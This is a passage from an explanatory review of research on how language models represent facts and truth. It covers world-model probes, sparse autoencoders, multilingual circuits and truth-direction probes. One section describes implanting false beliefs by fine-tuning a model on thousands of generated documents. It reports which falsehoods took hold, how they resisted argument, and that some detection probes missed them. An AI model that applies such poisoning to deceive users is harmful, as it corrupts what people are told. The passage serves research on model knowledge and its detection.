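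The first piece of evidence is that a probe could predict, before Alpaca (an early instruction-trained model) began answering a question, whether its answer would be truthful. The probe's accuracy varied by topic and was at most about 70 per cent. The questions came from TruthfulQA, where you can often tell from a question's wording what sort of person would ask it.

They also trained Alpaca further on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on unrelated ones. Human judges rated 32 per cent of its answers truthful before this training and 58 per cent after. Training it on false answers instead lowered the figure to 7 per cent. The same amount of training on ordinary trivia didn't help, so the improvement didn't come only from practice with the question format.

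This result might partly reflect a habit of answering "no", since many of the questions contain a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Training on false answers lowered it to 31 per cent. There is thus stronger evidence that a model can become generally untruthful than that it can become generally truthful.

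Joshi and colleagues ran the most direct test, training small transformers on invented arithmetic. They gave each operator two meanings and randomly picked one as the true one, so combining 3 and 2 might give 5 (true) or 1 (false). Each equation began with a label for the source that wrote it. In one corpus, some sources used the true meaning of every operator at least 80 per cent of the time, and others used it at most 20 per cent of the time. In another, each source was truthful about some operators and not others, so no group of sources was generally truthful.

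The researchers then added sources whose equations the model had seen with three operators, and tested how it would continue their equations with a fourth. When the corpus had a truthful group, the model predicted that a source that was truthful about the first three operators would also be truthful about the fourth. Without such a group, it predicted that the most truthful new source would be wrong about the fourth, because the most similar source in the training data was wrong about that operator.

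Probes on the first kind of model could recover both the true and the false answer just before the model produced one. The model seems to have computed both and then selected one according to the source. If larger models do the same, this could explain why a little fine-tuning changes truthfulness so much, since the training would only need to change which answer the model selects, not teach it new facts.

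The true meaning was chosen at random, so only the researchers' label distinguished the truthful group in these equations. The model learned which sources agree with each other. This helps it estimate truth only where reliable sources resemble one another more than they resemble unreliable ones, and sources don't necessarily resemble one another just because they are reliable.

### Formal style and agreement with other sources

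The style of a document also affects how much a model learns from it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of each. For example, a newspaper-style text might give one date of birth and a novel-style passage a different one. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on both and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. A model with no preference would favour each style half the time.

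| Comparison | How often the first style won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Good and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test statements were themselves written in the style of a novel, so the model wasn't just matching the style of the question. The effect ranged from 80 per cent for dates of birth to 55 per cent for employers. Larger Pythia models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

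Li and colleagues suggest that a model favours text with features that usually go with agreement between texts. To test this, they attributed biographies to invented newspapers. For some people, other texts mostly supported one group of newspapers. For the rest, there was only one biography from each group, and no other text supported either. The model came to prefer the group that other texts had supported, even for people with only those two biographies. When both groups had equal support, it showed almost no preference.

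Judging sources by their agreement with other texts is reasonable, and people do much the same. But the model can only measure agreement with the rest of its corpus, so on a subject where most texts repeat an error, it would favour the sources that repeat it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) raises a closely related possibility, that models learn during training to give more weight to documents that look reliable.

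### Implanting false facts in a trained model

None of this shows what happens when a model that already has extensive knowledge is trained on a new and consistent falsehood. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been post-trained. For each of 24 false facts, they had another language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that all treated the fact as true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama on the mixture with the usual next-token loss.

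One of the false facts was that cakes bake best at 450°F, instead of the usual 350°F. The fine-tuned model repeated this and also used the higher temperature when writing software for a smart oven. The false fact affected its answers about safety in commercial bakeries too. Telling the model that it had just learned something false, and should reason from first principles, made little difference. A four-turn argument with another model didn't usually change its answers either. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, letting it reason for longer before answering didn't consistently help it to reject the falsehoods.

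How easily a false fact took hold depended on how plausible it was to the model beforehand:

| Type of false fact | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recent event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Absorbed; often plausible to the model already |
| Recent event within the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly absorbed |
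| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly absorbed |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Partly absorbed; often failed under scrutiny |

The probability the original model gave to the false version predicted success fairly well, accounting for about 60 per cent of the variation on most tests. Plausible falsehoods generally needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and more documents continued to help with the least plausible falsehoods.

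The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, and the law affected its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. But when the researchers showed the model a text stating the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the error. The new rule had not fully replaced the old one, and the model used one or the other depending on the question.

Signs of this also appeared inside the network. For most of the facts, an ordinary truth probe classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false, but it mostly did not do so for the worst contradictions. In a smaller model, probes trained to find implanted falsehoods caught most of them but missed all those about events after the training data ended. Slocum and colleagues caution that such a probe might be detecting quirks of machine-written text rather than the model's disbelief.

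Clear statements of the false fact and consistency between documents made the training effective, much more than realism did. Using many kinds of document hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it greatly increased how far the falsehood spread to related ones. Attributing the documents to well-known institutions, to fictional ones or to nobody made no difference. This seems to conflict with the preference for formal sources, but in that experiment documents in different styles contradicted each other within the same training data, whereas here all the new documents agreed. The credibility of a source may have little effect on a model when there is no rival source to compare it with.

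These were also very favourable conditions for teaching a model something false. The false documents made up half of the fine-tuning data, the model saw them after all its other training, and the data included no organised rebuttal. On the open internet, a false claim appears alongside corrections and everything else that people write on the subject. The model probably resisted the inverse cube law because many other things it had learned depend on the real law, rather than because the claim was false in itself.

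One of Krestnikov's results also supports this. When problems with a consistent false rule included checks that tied them to other kinds of mathematics, pair accuracy in the smallest models rose from 47 to 71 per cent. Krestnikov doesn't report the summed share for that test, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result suggests that a consistent falsehood is harder to sustain when it has to fit with other facts, as most false claims about the world eventually do.

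## Abstract concepts inside large networks

A false law of gravity can conflict with the rest of what a model has learned only if the network connects the law to things that depend on it, such as falling objects and planetary orbits. The network could do this by using one internal representation of gravity wherever gravity matters. Researchers would call such a representation abstract if it responded to the same concept across different wordings, languages and, if the model accepts them, images. Changing the representation should also change the output in ways that fit the concept. This second requirement is needed because a network's activations contain a lot of information that has no effect on what it writes.

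### Methods for finding a concept

The simplest method is to train a probe to predict a property from the network's activations. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations. A non-linear probe is a small network that can find more complicated patterns, but it may compute the property from raw information about the input instead of reading a value the network has already computed. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. If the probe does much better on the trained network, training has made the property easier to read from the activations.

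A probe finds only the property that somebody trained it to find. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into separately readable parts, called features, without any labels. The method assumes that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, and that they fit in more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. If $\mathbf x$ is the vector of activations for one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

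$$\hat{\mathbf x}=\mathbf b+\sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\mathbf d_i .$$

Here $\mathbf b$ is a constant, $\mathbf d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$, which is never negative, measures how active that feature is. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf x)\,\|\mathbf d_i\|,$$

where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second makes active features costly, so that the autoencoder describes each token with only a few of them. For a word in a travel guide, the description might be 8 units of "Golden Gate Bridge" and 3 of "tourist attraction", with millions of other features at zero. The names are the researchers' interpretations, based on the passages that activate each feature most strongly.

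Neither method shows that the network uses what the researchers have found. To test that, they change the network's activations partway through the computation, for example by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to them.

### Board states in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any opposing discs caught in a line between two of the player's own. A transcript lists only the squares played, so a reader has to reconstruct the board to work out which moves are legal. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million transcripts of random legal games. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another model, trained without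 any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

Non-linear probes could read the contents of each board square (black, white or empty) from the trained network with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. Linear probes never got below 20 per cent, so the network did not seem to represent the board linearly.

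*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the earlier probes had tested for the wrong concept. Linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy when they classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next. If the network stores "mine" as a direction, a probe for "black" has to read that direction with opposite signs on alternate turns, which a fixed weighted sum can't do. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks a concept.

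They also tested whether the network uses this board. In 1,000 positions, they added a direction to the activations to change the owner of one disc, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Edits that erased a disc worked even better.

The network seems to use shortcuts as well as the board. In the second half of a game, it often had the right list of legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, but changing its internal representation of the board still changed its predictions in those positions. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used a different method on seven families of model, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence that they learn the board.

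### Places and dates

Text describes the real world much less completely than a transcript describes a game. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used linear probes to read the locations of places, and the dates of people and events, from the activations of Llama 2 models. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) describes this result as a map of the world that appears when the model's representations of places are projected onto a suitable plane.

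The network might have learned this map from which places appear together in text, since articles about Lyon mention Grenoble more often than Osaka, but that would still be a way of learning geography. It is harder to tell whether the network uses the map. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, point out that many properties can be readable from the same activations, and that an ordinary probe can't distinguish the ones a network uses from the rest. A readable map is therefore weaker evidence of use than the Othello result, where changing the representation of the board changed the moves.

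### Features that respond across languages and images

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

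One feature in the largest autoencoder responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge. It also had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in each of several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It responded to pictures of the bridge too, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

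A feature for errors in computer code is a better example of abstraction, because the errors it responded to look so different as text. It was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero, and on text given to a function that takes a number. It did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers raised the feature's activity on correct code, the model invented an error message. When they lowered it on faulty code, the model gave the output the code would have produced without the bug.

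These are selected examples, and the method misses many concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports features for only about 60 per cent of them, even in the largest autoencoder. Whether a concept had its own feature depended strongly on how often it appeared in text. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need an autoencoder with roughly a billion working features. A missing feature therefore doesn't mean that the network lacks the concept, which it might represent by combining other features. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that just under half of the features seem interpretable, and that Claude itself did the interpreting.

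### Shared circuits

A feature that responds in many languages might still play a different role in each. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore traced how features influence one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for part of the network from 30 million readable features, used it to diagram the main influences on one answer, and tested the diagram by intervening in the original network.

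They asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the multilingual parts of the diagrams, 20 were active for all three prompts, though only 10 were influential enough to remain in all three diagrams after simplification. The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time:

| Change to the activations | Result in each language |
|---|---|
| "Opposite" features replaced by "synonym" features from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" |
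| "Small" features replaced by "hot" features from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" |
| Features for one language replaced by those for another | The same answer in the new language |

Features taken from English thus worked in French and Chinese, though switching to synonyms required setting them to about six times their normal strength. The multilingual features also had stronger direct effects on English words than on words in other languages.

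The same network reused arithmetic in unexpected places. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active on "36+59". It was also active when the network had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

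Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. Both Claude models had also been post-trained, so these results don't isolate what next-token training contributes. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, give more direct evidence because they trained their own models on different mixtures of languages. Those models also used very similar features across languages, and processed each language differently when turning the result back into words.

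### Whether different networks converge

If networks learn abstract concepts because the world has a certain structure, different networks should learn similar ones. *The Same but Different* found evidence that English and Chinese models use the same circuit for a grammatical process. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the much broader Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the hypothesis that images and texts are like projections of one underlying reality, and that more capable models move towards a shared representation of its statistical structure.

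To compare two networks of different sizes, researchers give them matching items, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other. They can use a local measure, for example by finding each item's ten nearest neighbours in each network and counting how many are the same, or a global measure, which compares the arrangement of all the items at once.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) found two reasons why these similarity scores can rise with model size even if the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks have more dimensions, which raises some scores by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. Two 12-layer networks have 144, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer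 matched, then measured how similar the networks appeared.

After the correction, most of the growth in global similarity disappeared, but larger models still agreed more about which items were neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that this agreement doesn't extend to how far apart the neighbours are. The correction is disputed. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting a best match across layers can remove a global trend, so they regard global convergence as an open question.

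Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the same representation. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that if we can freely stretch and rotate one network's representation to fit another's, a match on a limited set of items can be almost trivial. If we require all distances to agree, networks of different widths generally won't match. The hypothesis can't be true or false until someone chooses a standard between these two.

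*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to a different step, inferring a single underlying reality from similar representations. The objection seems right for language models, since they learn from many of the same documents and could learn the same popular errors. Agreement between text and image networks is better evidence of a single reality, because what a photograph shows doesn't depend on what writers believe.

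### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The strongest evidence against inferring too much from a model's good predictions comes from an experiment on planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler described these orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also applies to other motion. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns that force.

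1. **Train on orbits.** They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the next position of each planet. It explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance in positions in new systems.
2. **Fine-tune on force.** They then trained the model further to output the gravitational force on a planet, using a small number of correct examples. If it had learned Newton's law, it should need few examples to get the rest right.
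3. **Find the implied law.** They used a program that searches for a simple formula to describe the model's force predictions.

Newton's law is $F\propto m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The formulas the program found were nothing like this. For one sample of solar systems, the best formula was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't include distance. The program found a different formula for each of four other samples. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

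Vafa and colleagues ran a related test on Othello. They fine-tuned models on small datasets whose made-up labels depended only on the board, then checked whether the models treated two sequences of moves alike when both led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and one with no Othello training scored 0.71. The Othello-trained model was also worse at telling different boards apart, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84 for the other model.

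Models tended to treat two boards as the same when both allowed the same next moves, which makes sense if next-token training mainly preserves the distinctions that affect the next token. This is compatible with the near-perfect probes of Nanda and colleagues, because a network can represent the full board without relying on it when it learns a new task from a few examples.

### Replies to the orbit experiment

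Liu and colleagues attribute the orbit model's failure to how its data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. At the start of training, the tokens for neighbouring intervals were no more related than any other two tokens. Liu and colleagues examined the published model and found that its tokens formed only a rough map of space, too distorted to give accurate values for the distances in Newton's law.

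They then trained transformers on simplified orbits with continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors didn't build up. What the models learned depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a linear probe could read the parameters of the ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$, the share of variance explained, was 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With two, the probe could read the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well.

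Two positions are enough for Newton because, for a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\mathbf r(t+\Delta t)\approx 2\,\mathbf r(t)-\mathbf r(t-\Delta t)+\mathbf a(t)\,\Delta t^2,$$

where $\mathbf r$ is the planet's position and $\mathbf a$ is its acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass. A model with only two positions can't fit a whole ellipse, so it has to work out the acceleration.

Transformers can learn a representation of force, but the models with the longer history predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The training objective favoured whichever description gave the better predictions. Here that was Kepler's, which is true of these orbits but doesn't extend to a dropped stone.

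Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue instead that fine-tuning destroyed what the test was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of recovering force in 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits:

| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
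| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

During full fine-tuning, the network's representations of speed and distance became much less readable. Internò and colleagues attribute this to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits the part of the original experiment that used only our solar system. It doesn't fit the part that produced the strange formulas, for which Vafa and colleagues describe fine-tuning on thousands of systems whose stars varied tenfold in mass.

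Internò and colleagues show that far more information about force can be easily read from the trained network than from its inputs. But a correlation of 0.91 leaves about a sixth of the variance unexplained, and a probe trained on correct forces doesn't show that the network uses them to predict orbits. A narrower version of the original finding still holds: good prediction didn't give this model a law it could readily apply to a new task.

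### Facts across languages

For a language model, the same question in another language can amount to a new task. If the concepts are shared, a fact learned mainly from English text should support an answer in Bulgarian, but often it doesn't. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) assembles 60,000 facts in 12 languages to study this, and describes models that hold a fact but often fail to express it outside English. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues) describes the same problem with questions that require two or more facts.

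*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) measured consistency across languages in four recent models: Gemma 3 12B, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen 3 30B and Llama 4 Maverick. It sampled 20 answers to each question in each language, translated them into English, and compared the distributions using the Jensen–Shannon distance. With base-2 logarithms, this distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If a model answers "Canberra" 90 per cent of the time in English and 50 per cent in Bulgarian, and "Sydney" otherwise, the distance is 0.38. All four models were inconsistent, and the amount of disagreement depended on the language.

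When a model answers the same factual question differently in different languages, the cause is often the names in the question. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) tested how well models translate the names of people, places and things, and found that they were more consistent about facts when they translated the names well. Adding the subject's English name to a question in another language substantially improved both accuracy and consistency. In those cases the model had learned the fact but couldn't reliably retrieve it from the foreign name. Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, found that consistency also varied with language family and script, and that one particular layer was a bottleneck for it.

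This fits the circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the middle layers were the most multilingual and the first and last were specific to each language. A network can share a concept across languages in its middle layers and still fail to reach it from a Bulgarian name or turn it into a Bulgarian answer. Further training can reduce the problem. Von Rad and colleagues found that training on correct answers gave the best accuracy on familiar question types but not the best consistency. A method that rewarded consistency across languages carried over best to freely written answers and new languages, at least in an already multilingual model.

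### Clear concepts in false claims

A model can give consistent answers across languages and still be wrong. If it always named Sydney as Australia's capital in both English and Bulgarian, the distance between its answers would be zero. Shared concepts let evidence from one language support an answer in another, and they can spread errors in the same way.

A concept such as Rwanda or addition is also neither true nor false by itself, though a claim that uses it can be. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to functions that add numbers, including those that did so only by calling another function. When they artificially activated this feature while the model read a function that multiplies 1 by 2, the model gave the output as 3 and wrote that the function returns the sum of its inputs. This description of the code was false, even though the model's concept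 of addition was sound and it added the numbers correctly.

Something similar can happen without interference. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with a separately computed last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. The concepts in that explanation and the sum were correct, but the network had used a different method. To find out whether a network distinguishes true claims from false ones, researchers have to look for signals that apply to whole statements, such as truth directions.

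## Linear signals of truth and how far they transfer

To find a truth direction, researchers start with true and false statements that are otherwise alike, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They run hundreds of these through a model and record one layer's activations at the last token, usually the full stop, where the model can have combined information from the whole sentence. They then look for a direction in these activations that separates the true statements from the false ones.

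Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, do this by subtracting the average activation for false statements, $\boldsymbol\mu^-$, from the average for true ones, $\boldsymbol\mu^+$. With $\boldsymbol\mu$ as the average over all the statements, the direction and the probe are

$$\boldsymbol\theta=\boldsymbol\mu^+-\boldsymbol\mu^-,\qquad p(\mathbf x)=\sigma\big(\boldsymbol\theta\cdot(\mathbf x-\boldsymbol\mu)\big).$$

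Here $\mathbf x$ is the activation for a new statement, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, with an average of (2, 1) for true statements and (0, 1) for false ones. The truth direction would be (2, 0) and the overall average (1, 1). A new statement with activation (1.8, 3) would score 2 × (1.8 − 1) = 1.6, which $\sigma$ converts to 0.83, so the probe would classify it as true. The second number has no effect because its average was the same in both groups.

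Probes like this often score almost perfectly on new statements of the same kind. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the probes themselves created the signal. On statements about animals, four types of probe all had an AUROC of 1.0 with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the network had random parameters. The signal therefore comes from training, and *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes one way it could form. Directions that also work on other kinds of statement are much harder to find.

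### Early claims

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for the signal without labelling any statement as true or false. Their method takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", and trains a probe to minimise

$$\big[1-p(x^+)-p(x^-)\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2.$$

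The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second stops the probe from setting both to 0.5. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was on average 4 per cent more accurate than asking the models directly.

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that accuracy was only 62.1 per cent for GPT-J, compared with 84.8 per cent for the best model. GPT-J was the only model in the study that, like today's chatbots, predicts each token from the ones before it. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B, a similar type of model from 2023, accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent. At the last layer, the probes gave plain statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, because they had learned to detect the word "not". Detecting "not" satisfies both terms of the formula without any information about truth.

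Marks and Tegmark used labelled statements that were simple enough that Llama 2 models had very likely learned the facts. Their probes transferred between topics and sentence structures. They could also make a model treat false statements as true, and vice versa, by changing its activations.

To find where the signal was, they gave Llama 2 13B a prompt that asked whether the statement about Chicago was true. They then replaced its activations, one position and layer at a time, with activations from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing the activations at the end of the statement pushed the answer towards "TRUE", so they looked for the truth direction there.

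Their results also depended on model size. In Llama 2 13B, the direction separating true from false statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y", but in the 70B model both forms shared a direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that less capable models might represent something like close association, as between Beijing and China, instead of truth.

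### Negated statements

Negation offers a simple test of whether a probe detects truth or only association, because "Beijing is not in China" links the same two places as "Beijing is in China" but is false. Levinstein and Herrmann trained small neural networks as probes on plain statements about six subjects, then tested them on statements about science. The probes classified 81 to 83 per cent of the plain science statements correctly, but only 37 to 41 per cent of the negated ones. Adding the plain science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to only 53–60 per cent.

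Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained such failures by proposing two directions. A general direction, $\mathbf t_G$, separates true from false in the same way for every statement. A polarity direction, $\mathbf t_P$, separates them one way for plain statements and the opposite way for negated ones. In simplified form,

$$\mathbf x\approx\boldsymbol\mu+\tau\,\mathbf t_G+\tau p\,\mathbf t_P,$$

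where $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one.

A probe that learns only from plain statements finds the direction $\mathbf t_G+\mathbf t_P$. But true and false negated statements differ along $\mathbf t_G-\mathbf t_P$, so the probe's success on them depends on

$$(\mathbf t_G+\mathbf t_P)\cdot(\mathbf t_G-\mathbf t_P)=\|\mathbf t_G\|^2-\|\mathbf t_P\|^2.$$

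The probe transfers if the general direction is stronger than the polarity direction, does no better than chance if the two are equally strong, and gets true and false the wrong way round if the polarity direction is stronger. Training on both kinds of statement makes it possible to isolate the general direction. A classifier based on the two directions reached 94 per cent accuracy on simple statements and 95 per cent on more complex lies, according to a summary of *Truth is Universal*.

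In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured both directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity direction explained about 38 per cent of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 per cent. By layer 16, the general direction was stronger.

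The probes behaved as the formula predicts. From layer 4 onwards, probes for plain facts about cities were almost perfect on those facts. On the negated versions, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 in layers 4 to 10, so they ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, they transferred well to the negated versions. A researcher who looked at only one layer would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model has a general truth direction, depending on whether they chose layer 7 or a middle layer.

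Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the model instead. Their probes failed on negated statements for all six topics in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and the layer they probed in the 8B model was at or next to the one where the two directions are equally strong. Some of the difference between models may therefore reflect the choice of layer. Probing too early a layer can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, though, because they used layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model.

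### Counting, arithmetic and prompts

Truth directions were less general on tasks that require several steps. Poulis and colleagues kept the subject matter the same, mostly the locations of cities, and varied how much work it took to check a statement:

| Task | Example | Result in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Two facts joined | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Probes for single facts transfer well |
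| Two-city list | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Marseille | Almost perfect with its own probe |
| Five-city list | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | AUROC 0.82 with its own probe, 0.57 with the two-city probe |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Strong, but only in later layers |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | AUROC below 0.65 with the probe for two operations |

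The two-city list requires no real counting, since it is enough to check whether both cities are in France. Performance fell at three cities and changed little with longer lists.

The decline may be partly because the models couldn't do the tasks. The false sums were wrong by at most 10, and Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the models could tell them from correct ones. If a model can't work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8), we have no reason to expect its activations to show whether 13 is right. The five-city list is better evidence of a limit on transfer, because a probe trained on that list found a fairly good signal that the two-city probe missed.

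Asking the model to judge a statement also changed the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the new directions for simple city facts were almost at right angles to the old ones. But transfer sometimes improved. On simple city facts, probes for sums with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 without the question and 1.0 with it. Probes for sums with two operations transferred poorly without the question but averaged 0.96 with it. Transfer to real counting remained poor. A prefix of random words didn't have the same effect, so the request for a judgement seems to matter, not just the extra text.

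### Exam questions and reworded statements

Bao and colleagues also tested probes for simple statements on the MMLU exam and on trivia questions. The probes worked on both, and usually did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. Including three wrong worked examples in the prompt made almost no difference. According to later work, *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that probes trained on one dataset lost about 25 per cent of their accuracy on other datasets, while training on more than 40 datasets made transfer much more reliable.

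When a probe fails on unfamiliar text, the network may still separate true statements from false ones, but along a different direction. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by training new probes on each altered version of their statements. They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, negated the statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. They used perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the model's average loss per token, to measure how unusual each version was.

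On the original simple statements, every method separated true from false in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an AUROC of at least 0.96. The score fell as changes to spelling, punctuation and word order made the text more unusual, even though each probe had trained on that kind of text. It fell just as fast on exam questions that the model had answered correctly before they were altered. Translation lowered the score more than its small effect on perplexity would suggest. Negation barely changed the score, which fits the two-direction account, since a probe trained on negated statements can learn whichever direction separates the true ones from the false ones.

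It is less clear how quickly the signal weakens. Haller and colleagues give a slope of −1.76 in one part of their paper and −0.53 in another for the same model, type of probe and exam. The decline was steepest in Llama 3.1 70B and nearly absent in Gemma 3 4B, so larger models weren't reliably more robust. Neither were subjects with more familiar wording.

### Added premises

A good estimate of truth should change when relevant evidence arrives and stay the same otherwise. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this by putting premises before a claim. One claim was that New York's shortest day is in June, and its premises were that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there.

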